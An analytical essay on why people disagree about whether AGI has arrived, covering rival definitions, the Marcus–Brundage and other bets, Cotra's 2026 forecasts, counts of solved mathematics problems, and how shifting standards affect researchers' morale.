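Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A language model such as Astra would need a robot body to attempt it, so the result would also depend on the robot's hands and cameras. People who understand AGI as a replacement for office staff can reasonably ignore the test, but it is relevant to anyone who takes "general" to include what an ordinary teenager can do in a kitchen.

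The verdicts differ mainly because the tests measure different abilities, and nobody has settled which abilities belong to general intelligence. A model's abilities are also very uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, a score few mathematicians could approach. The same model failed more than half of AutomationBench, a gap that an average of about 70% would hide.

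The society also asked which system the claims concern. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the two statements, and the society treats it as relevant evidence of the broader capabilities the company is developing. But an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then translated into a formal language and verified. A company's systems could together amount to AGI, with one making discoveries and another operating software, even if none of them is AGI on its own. Brockman's "we're there" could therefore be true of OpenAI's combined systems but not of the model it sells.

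### Work, learning and breadth

The charter defines AGI by the work a machine can do, regardless of whether it thinks as people do. One advantage is that economists already collect data on work. But the wording leaves open whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers spend on wages. The last of these depends on price, as Patel's revenue measure does. Suppose AI learns to do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks, each worth $1, and competition then pushes the price of those 60 down to one cent. AI's share of economically valuable work falls from 60% to about 1.5%, even though it still does the same 60 tasks. Fixing the list of tasks and their prices at a date before AI began to do them would avoid this problem.

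Financial markets offer an indirect check on the economic claim. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should show it. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In a standard model,

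r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in what they can consume, and θ is how fast extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Roytburg's headline says that the market "doesn't care" about Huang's announcement. That is some evidence that investors do not expect an explosion. It is much weaker evidence that AGI has not arrived, since investors can be wrong, and a machine could meet the other definitions and still be too expensive, or too restricted by law, to transform the economy.

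Learning efficiency, Chollet's standard, produces different results for the same model depending on what counts as experience. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly all of ARC's levels, so within a game it learned faster than people do. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also counts the training. He says that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people do after reading far less. A large model trains on thousands of times as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, and if those words are added to the moves in the game, Astra is a very slow learner. Neither count is obviously right. Training could be left out because it happens once and serves every later task, as schooling does for a person, but a child who needed that much schooling would be considered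 a slow learner.

Many people mean breadth when they talk about AGI, and they often confuse it with level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the two are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a much more demanding standard. According to Bauschard, he wants the full range of human cognitive abilities at a reasonably consistent level, so a system that is brilliant in one setting and helpless in another does not qualify.

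| What AGI requires | Language models of 2023 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth at any level | Yes | Yes |
| A person's full range of abilities, with few gaps | No | Not shown; large gaps remain |
| Beating people at most economically valuable work | No | Not shown |
| Learning as efficiently as people, counting only practice at the task | No | Yes, on ARC's games |
| Learning as efficiently as people, counting training too | No | No |

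Most people in this dispute could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they would judge it by different rows.

### Raising and lowering the bar

Musser thinks the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance, but that the leading companies are now trying to get rid of it.

Huang's remark about "certain tasks" sets a low bar, since the "general" in AGI is meant to exclude systems that are good only at certain tasks. By that standard, Deep Blue would have been AGI for chess in 1997. Agüera y Arcas also has a low bar, but he set it in 2023 and did not lower it to include Astra, which makes his claim open to argument in a way that Huang's is not.

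People have raised the standard for AGI by confusing it with superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The lack of creativity may be a fair objection. But a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do would be at the level of an accomplished scientist, which would count in Astra's favour under any definition that requires human-level ability. Hassabis has suggested an even harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. This would be an excellent test of originality, but almost nobody alive at the time except Einstein could have passed it, so failing it would not show that a machine falls short of an ordinary person.

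Each side has something to gain. A company that announces AGI gets headlines and investment, and may sell more chips. A critic known for doubt can put off admitting an error by setting a high bar, and Marcus also has a bet to win. These motives are good reasons to ask for written definitions, but they are weak evidence of who is right, partly because the same motive can explain both a claim and its opposite. TechSpot saw a sales pitch both in Huang's announcement and in the earnings call where he dismissed the whole idea of AGI and stressed the need for more computing power.

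### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, but OpenAI stated publicly that Microsoft's licences covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. Declaring AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best later work, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer a looser definition than Microsoft did.

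The two companies dealt with this partly by setting a profit threshold. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement under which the test was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. This test is far more precise than the charter because an accountant could check it, but it has little to do with intelligence. Apple makes about that much in a good year, mostly from phones, and a narrow AI product with enough customers could do the same, while a highly intelligent system would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

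Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. By September 2026 the AGI trigger seems to have been removed from the agreement. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that AGI was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman did not correct this. Bauschard reports that Brockman acknowledged the change at the launch and described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

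Under the old terms, Brockman's "we're there" would have been a step towards a legal claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, and Microsoft's lawyers would have asked for the evidence. In September, he could offer it as an opinion with no contractual consequences. He may still have been sincere, but the statement is less informative than one OpenAI would have had to defend.

### Arriving at a vague destination

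In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. Irving is cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that Reed describes as pursuing neglected ideas for making AI safe. He argued that a vague destination is clear from far away but disputed on arrival. People setting out from New York know which way to go and know that they are not there yet. Once they reach the outskirts, one passenger says they have arrived, another wants to see the water, and a third will not be satisfied until they are in San Francisco, though none of them has changed their mind.

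Brockman similarly told Stratechery that the founders of his company, OpenAI, had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Suppose people's thresholds for AGI are spread evenly between 10 and 20 on a scale of ability, and the best AI improves by 2 units a year. While the best AI is below 10, everyone agrees that AGI has not arrived. The dispute begins when it reaches 10, divides people equally at 15 and ends at 20, five years after it started. Faster progress would shorten the dispute. But if people keep raising their thresholds as fast as AI improves, the dispute continues for as long as AI improves.

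Hanna and Bender do not expect AGI to arrive, because in their view the term never referred to any particular technology. They argue that people define it to suit their business interests or ideology, and that its real purpose is to inspire awe, attract public and private money and discourage regulation. If they are right, the definitions would probably not converge as AI improves. Companies would probably announce AGI when they have something to sell and drop the word when it no longer helps them.

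Their account fits some of what has happened well. The $100 billion test was plainly a business arrangement, and Huang's standard changed between March, August and September without explanation. Their view also explains why definitions of AGI can differ in more than how much ability they require, which Irving's comparison leaves out. Agüera y Arcas complains that some people now use AGI to mean a machine with consciousness or a soul. Greater ability might never bring AI closer to that.

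But a vague term can still have meaning. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, people with very different definitions of AGI all agreed that Deep Blue did not meet them, which would be hard to explain if the word meant nothing. Many of them also agree on what Astra can and cannot do. Irving's comparison explains that agreement better than Hanna and Bender's argument does.

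The two views can be tested against each other. If interests decide the matter, someone's employer should help predict whether they think AGI is here. If Irving is right, the definition they wrote down beforehand should help more. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis both work for Google's parent company, and their standards are about as far apart as any in this dispute. Two people are a tiny sample, but a survey could put both questions to thousands of AI researchers and be repeated as the models improve.

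## Forecasts and bets that fix the test in advance

If people write down a criterion before a machine is tested on it, others can easily check whether they change it later. A complete record gives the task, the deadline, the judge and the forecaster's probability. A forecast that AI will write a great novel can never turn out false if it has no deadline, and both sides can claim to have won if they haven't named a judge. A forecast that AI "could" write one, with no probability attached, is consistent with either outcome.

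A probability also lets other people score the forecast. The *Brier score* squares the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage fixed most of these terms in the bet that Marcus later cited against Astra. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), they listed ten tasks. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't.

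At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance of winning.

| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
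| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

One reader made the same objection as Forrester, pointing out that hardly any people can produce books, screenplays and discoveries of that quality. The arithmetic supports this objection, because a system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete six tasks and still need two of the four hardest to reach eight. However, Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that seven would be evidence against it, so Marcus could win the bet even if AGI had arrived.

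A panel acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with broad discretion. A task counts if AI could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This rule stops Marcus from winning merely because no company expected to profit from a task, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could do something it has never attempted.

The two men have already publicly agreed to make one task easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof-checking task, they limited it to proofs that rest on mathematics already in formal libraries or that need only a little extra reading beyond them. They set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20, which is still strict. A system with an independent 95% chance on each paper would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

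The review *2025 in AI predictions* judged that by the end of that year AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not four of the ten tasks. AI has since progressed fastest in mathematics. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs was changing mathematics, which puts the proof-checking task within reach. Progress on the games task is less clear. According to Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, Claude models finished two Pokémon games in May and June, but both games are decades old and the bet requires success at almost any new game.

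The judges could disagree about the discovery task. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The result is clearly important, but the bet requires a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery with "little or no human involvement". The judges would have to decide whether a proof is that kind of discovery and how much Alpöge contributed.

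The two writing-prize tasks look further off, since Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor in August. If AI fails at both, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks to win.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published ten forecasts of this kind on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. Cotra scored the forecasts early, in August.

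| Area | 80% forecast | Status on 13 August | 20% forecast | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a somewhat coherent plot | Not met, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
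| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel better than *Long Live the Queen* | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track.

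This estimate depends heavily on whether the doubtful cases count. The probabilities imply that AI should do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so at an even pace AI should have done three. It had clearly done two, or four if we include the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which puts it either a third below or a third above that pace. Cotra also had other reasons to think progress was fast, including a forecast of METR's time horizon that Cotra already considered much too low in March.

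The choice of judge can also affect the result. In January, Cotra planned to have friends who understand AI well judge any task that was hard to test. In August, Cotra had two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the scoring. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done. When Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

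The wording of the harder game-playing forecast also changed slightly. In January it compared AI with "a top player", and in August with a top player who had played for 50 hours. The later version is more precise and probably easier to reach. The change didn't affect the verdict, because AI agents were still well below that level.

### A forecast met in spirit

People can disagree about whether a forecast has come true even when they have its exact words, as happened with Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper. Cotra had given AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that "could get published" in a top journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. When Cotra announced that AI had reached this milestone, several people replied that it still couldn't explain its research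 well enough to write the paper.

Cotra accepted that this made the result ambiguous, but judged the forecast "beaten in spirit" because in January Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The objectors read the text more accurately, since it asked for a paper, and they were not moving the goalposts by insisting on one. Cotra was not being dishonest either, having given the event only a 20% chance, so that counting it as met makes Cotra's own record worse.

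If the likelier outcome occurs in eight of the ten forecasts, the average Brier score is 0.16 ((8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10). If the forecast about the paper was one of those eight and the judge then decides that AI did write it, the score rises to 0.22, not far from the 0.25 that anyone could get by always saying 50%.

Cotra could have avoided the dispute by making separate forecasts about the result and the writing. Requiring a journal to accept the paper would also have been clearer, but peer review in mathematics often takes more than a year, and the forecast had to be settled by December.

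An inaccurate starting figure can also make a numerical forecast less accurate. Cotra predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in 2025, but the organisers who settled the question put it at $30.5 billion. Cotra had started from the organisers' figure of about $4.5 billion for 2024, which a friend later thought was less accurate than $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth factor to the higher figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, much closer to the result.

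### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. They chose conditions that such people should expect AI to meet on the way there, with versions of the bet for 2026 and 2030. Their list included these seven:

| Condition | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | Leading models average above 90%, but an average can hide a weak subject |
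| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| Above 80%, on the first try, on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Unclear, since few developers still report APPS scores |
| A gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge | Met in 2025 on an ordinary reading |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear |
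| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at close to human speed | Probably not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Depends on what counts as a major mistake |

Even the gold medal is open to argument. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). But the IMO Grand Challenge required an open-source program that produced computer-checkable proofs. Gemini is not open source and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Someone who had bet that AI could do the mathematics would say they had won, but the other bettor could refuse to pay because Gemini hadn't met the challenge's rules.

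Checking the cost condition requires figures that companies seldom publish. At a rent of $3 an hour each, the 100,000 chips that Huang mentioned for Astra would cost $1 billion in about 139 days, so whether the condition is met depends on the length of the run and the price per chip.

AI has done best on the conditions made up of questions with definite answers, and worst on those involving the robot and the car. In 2025 Besiroglu made another bet, this time with Litt, that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of $100,000 or less each.

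### Whose forecasts get a grade

Even when forecasts are written down in advance, reviewers have reached opposite conclusions about whether people expect too much of AI or too little. Of the five forecasts the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about the IMO gold medal had come true. A month later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

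These reviewers graded predictions by different people. The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", which people who expect little to happen rarely make. *2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates, and warned that people who make notable short-term forecasts tend to expect impressive AI.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped write. They estimated that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a gain predicted to take 12 months would take about 18 (12 ÷ 0.65), and at 75% it would take 16. Progress could be that much slower than the scenario predicted and still be well ahead of the superforecasters' predictions.

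### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics can serve as a test that nobody designed for AI. In December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures named on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years. If that rate applied to djbinder's list, mathematicians would resolve about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years (1 − 0.5^0.34), which fits the total for 1992 to 2025. In six months they would resolve about 0.35. The recent rate was therefore about 90 times the historical rate, more than any plausible difference between the two lists could explain.

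djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians mention a problem because it is famous or matters to their work, whether or not a machine has failed at it. Unlike the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam, this rule does not remove problems that turn out to be easy for AI.

Ranking by mentions also keeps trivial problems out. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that anyone can invent open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, and that most are not worth attention. Without a rule for which problems matter, enthusiasts and sceptics could each cite thousands of trivial problems, solved or unsolved, to support their view.

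The success rate depends on which problems and results are counted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. That is about 9%, or 6% if we count only the problems solved in full. The same release covered 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), or 18%. ProofAtlas has AI models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important, so its list reflects the models' preferences.

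In August, before most of these results, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that 3 of the 50 open problems on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* list had been solved. Epoch AI had chosen the problems because they were meaningful to mathematicians, without trying to make them hard for AI.

Some bias remains in djbinder's ranking. Famous problems attract more effort from AI companies, so a larger share of the top 100 may be solved than of equally hard but obscure problems. Papers also tend to mention conjectures with a name and an exact statement. Much of mathematics consists of finding the right definition or a better way to think about a subject, and a list of conjectures doesn't measure progress on that work.

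The count also covers solutions that people found with heavy help from AI. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It rejected one case because the authors couldn't separate their own reasoning from the AI's. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis might not count under that rule either.

The date a problem is marked as solved can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) examines problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which AI had its greatest early successes. On a website that tracks them, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta notes that mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier.

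A fixed list helps answer the common objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples and leaves real proofs to people. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples were about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples were 21% of the results in OpenAI's release.

The list will stay useful only if nobody refreshes it. If someone ranks the 100 most-discussed open problems again next year, the 32 solved ones will be gone, and those that remain will be problems that AI has probably tried and failed to solve. The new list would then have the same fault as an adversarially filtered test, though unintentionally. ProofAtlas avoids this by keeping resolved problems from earlier editions at their original ranks.

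### Tasks that are easy to specify

All these lists favour tasks that people can describe exactly. Cotra chose the 2026 milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and acknowledged that this also makes them "disproportionately easier for AI systems". As with METR's checkable tasks, developers can train models on anything with a clear rule for success. They can't train a model to plan weddings in the same way, because nobody can hold enough weddings to find out which plans work.

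Even a fixed list can therefore overstate progress. Suppose that 30% of all work is easy to specify, and that AI can do 80% of that work and 20% of the rest. It can then do 38% of all work (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%). But if 90% of the tasks on a list are easy to specify, AI will do 74% of the list. If AI then improves only at easily specified tasks, from 80% to 90%, its score on the list will rise by 9 percentage points, while the share of all work it can do will rise by 3.

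Cotra's results fit this pattern, with mathematics furthest ahead and party planning in doubt. For the same reason, when the milestones came early, Cotra did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme events, such as AI taking over nearly all AI research.

Forecasters can include messier tasks, but the result then depends more on the judge. Marcus and Brundage, for example, asked for Pulitzer-calibre books, and their judges may well disagree about what that means. Patel found a better compromise in 2025, before he shortened his forecasts. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he gave 2028 as his median date for AI to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the return. Patel would know whether it had done the job properly, and developers couldn't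 train a model on that exact job. One business is a small sample, but a forecaster could ask the owners of a hundred businesses to set the same task and judge the results.

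## What this way of judging does to researchers' morale and choices

Researchers also use lists of unsolved tasks to judge which work will earn them credit, so changing a list can affect what they work on and whether they want to carry on. With a *moving standard*, researchers build a system that succeeds at a task but get no credit because people stop counting the task, which should discourage them. With a *vanishing problem*, a machine succeeds so fast that researchers working on the same task by other means lose their question. This should discourage them even if everyone agrees that the machine's success counts.

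### Working programs that lost the name

The *AI winter* of the late 1980s, when funding for AI fell sharply and many people stopped using the name, is the obvious place to look for a moving standard. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on press reports and more than twenty interviews, Phillips (1999) studied companies that sold expert systems and the special computers they ran on. People in the industry remarked that they stopped calling a program AI once it was successful. Phillips also quotes the investment banker William Janeway, who said at a 1983 MIT colloquium that the parts of AI worth financing "may be the ones that by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". Janeway was probably not avoiding a discredited name, since the AI boom was only beginning.

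By the end of the decade the name "AI" was discredited. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field based on archives and 45 interviews, quotes John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition at BBN Technologies. Makhoul recalled that "AI" had become "a dirty word" because of hype. An embarrassing name gives everyone a reason to drop it, including people whose programs don't work. The fact that companies avoided the word after the crash is weak evidence of a moving standard, since under a moving standard only working programs should lose the name.

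Relabelling could still have hurt the researchers who kept calling their work AI. Suppose a funder backs 100 AI projects and 30 succeed. If 20 of the successes become known as ordinary software, AI appears to have had 10 successes in 80 projects, a rate of 12.5% instead of 30%. McCorduck's "odd paradox" describes this loss, but there is little sign that the loss caused the AI winter.

Phillips mostly blamed the companies, which sold general tools that customers had to work hard to adapt, wrote them in a programming language that few corporate departments used, and were slow to notice the rise of the personal computer. Customers used very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was around $400 million, which was disappointing without any change in standards. The US military's research agency,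 DARPA, also cut its spending, which hurt companies that depended on government contracts. According to Koch and Peterson, academic jobs disappeared along with the grants, and researchers left for industry. Researchers would have had good reason to be discouraged even if they had received full credit for every program that worked.

### Did a speech test bring on the winter?

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different cause, DARPA's first speech recognition benchmark. The article reports that in 1987 the benchmark showed that the best AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods. It says this "helped to usher in an AI winter", and that interest and funding then declined for 25 years. If that account is right, the benchmark badly damaged the field's morale.

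Quanta links to Koch and Peterson's history for this, but they tell nearly the opposite story. In their account, the failure of expert systems gave DARPA the chance to try a new way of awarding money. Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed in 1985 that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won decisively.

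The order of events is less clear than Koch and Peterson suggest. Sears made the proposal in 1985, and Phillips found that the business press still called AI "hot" in 1986, so the contest was not simply a response to the crash. Their account of speech research is also hard to reconcile with Quanta's. A scathing 1969 letter by John Pierce of Bell Labs had largely ended funding for such work until 1986, so the contest brought money back to the subject.

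The result was also a setback only for rule-based AI. The statistical method, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", belongs to machine learning, the branch of AI that produced today's systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's contests with helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. The contest may well have made it harder for rule-based groups to win grants, but that falls far short of a winter for the whole field.

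The AI winter did not last 25 years, either. Koch and Peterson describe the 1990s and 2000s as a productive time for machine learning. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, Winston summarised a 1997 briefing where Microsoft, Disney and others discussed products that used AI. The first of the briefing's main messages was "AI is back". Winston had a reason to be upbeat, since he was presenting MIT's work to corporate managers, but the products were real. DARPA's largest AI programme of the period, Strategic Computing, ran until 1993. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of a history of that programme, attributes the programme's mixed results to technical obstacles that nobody could have overcome at the time.

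### Problems that vanished

Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, have described seeing their research problems vanish. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former members of the field about the arrival of large language models. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on the subjects of recent students' dissertations. Work that had taken a student five years looked as if it would take a month. Callison-Burch called the experience a "career-existential crisis".

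ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had the same effect on far more people. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that rivals often beat researchers to a particular result, but that ChatGPT had made entire types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics. A week later, someone at a major conference asked whether that conference would be the last one.

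Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student, knew of nobody who quit, but described "a bit of quiet quitting", with people dragging their feet or becoming cynical. Many who had started their dissertations had to change direction because a language model now solved their problem and left nothing intellectually interesting.

These researchers were not complaining that people had denied the machine's success. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, stayed calm because she did not think it had succeeded. "I don't think we've actually solved the problem," she said, adding that people had reason to be upset only if they believed language was "done". Refusing to count a machine's success can therefore protect morale, which would give researchers a motive to move the goalposts. Rogers, however, may have been applying the standard she had always held.

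Looking for the next thing a model cannot do can also be hard on researchers. In late 2023 Yejin Choi showed that GPT models that seemed good at multiplication became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. Colleagues reacted emotionally, and some asked whether the experiments had been done correctly. Choi thought such work was important but did not want to be only a "negative naysayer", and turned to other problems.

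Other interviewees described disruptions besides losing their research problems. Days after ChatGPT's release, Nazneen Rajani's manager at the AI company Hugging Face called to say that the company had fired part of the research team and that the rest would have to build or adapt large models. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered leaving because the important work seemed to be in industry. Jobs and corporate money could explain both cases.

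*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023), an essay for university researchers who feel "depressed" in the everyday sense, attributes the feeling mainly to money. It compares an academic whose topic attracts OpenAI or DeepMind to the owner of a small-town shop when Walmart opens next door. One experiment, in which an AI agent learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft, used 720 processors for nine days, or about 156,000 processor-hours (720 × 9 × 24). If a processor-hour costs $2, a lab with $50,000 can buy 25,000 hours, less than a sixth of what this experiment needed, and most experiments fail the first time.

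Togelius and Yannakakis suggest working on small models, on subjects that companies ignore, or on ideas that "shouldn't work". Both have tenure and say they wrote mainly for junior colleagues, many of whom had told them they were worried. They did not count how many, and Quanta's 19 interviewees are not a random sample, so the two accounts show that both causes exist but not how common either is.

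Some researchers found new problems to work on in the models' failures. Kalika Bali, of Microsoft Research India, noticed that developers there planned to have a model answer in English and then translate its answers. A math problem about dividing a key lime pie means little to most people in India, even in a good Hindi translation. Bali became interested in making models that recognize such cultural differences.

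### Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

Many mathematicians are now going through something similar. Braverman (2026) writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that great advances normally bring plain excitement, but recent AI proofs have brought "a mix of fascination and unease". Braverman objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it treats mathematicians as spectators, and wants them to ask instead what they will make happen.

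Outsiders describe the mood in stronger terms. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, sees mathematicians "panicking" because someone without advanced training can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, reports the argument that universities can no longer promise new doctoral students that they will be the first to discover something. Neither surveyed mathematicians, so Braverman's more moderate description is better evidence of the mood.

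Students might worry more than professors because a student may have built a whole thesis around one problem, while a professor can drop a problem after six months and start another. If every open problem had a 32% chance of being solved in each half-year, the recent rate for the 100 most-discussed ones, a student's problem would have about a 5% chance of staying unsolved through a four-year doctorate (0.68⁸). That chance is probably higher for a less famous problem.

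Some proposed remedies would hold people to a moving standard. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would remain for things like choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a new concept. Suppose a proof has ten parts, and the tools can reproduce four of them when the mathematician finishes and seven when a hiring committee reads it. The mathematician then gets credit for three parts instead of six, although the proof is the same. This is not moving the goalposts in the strict sense, because Guo's rule does not change, but the effect on the mathematician would be almost the same. Judging a paper by the tools available when it appeared would avoid the problem.

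In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, wants institutions to announce their new expectations immediately. Harlev asks hiring committees to name, in this year's job advertisements, the activities they think will stay valuable as AI improves, and to weight those activities heavily when hiring. Applicants would then know in advance how they will be judged. However, Harlev also says that opinion about what AI could do in mathematics changed completely within half a year, so a student who trains for several years to meet this year's list may find that committees have replaced it.

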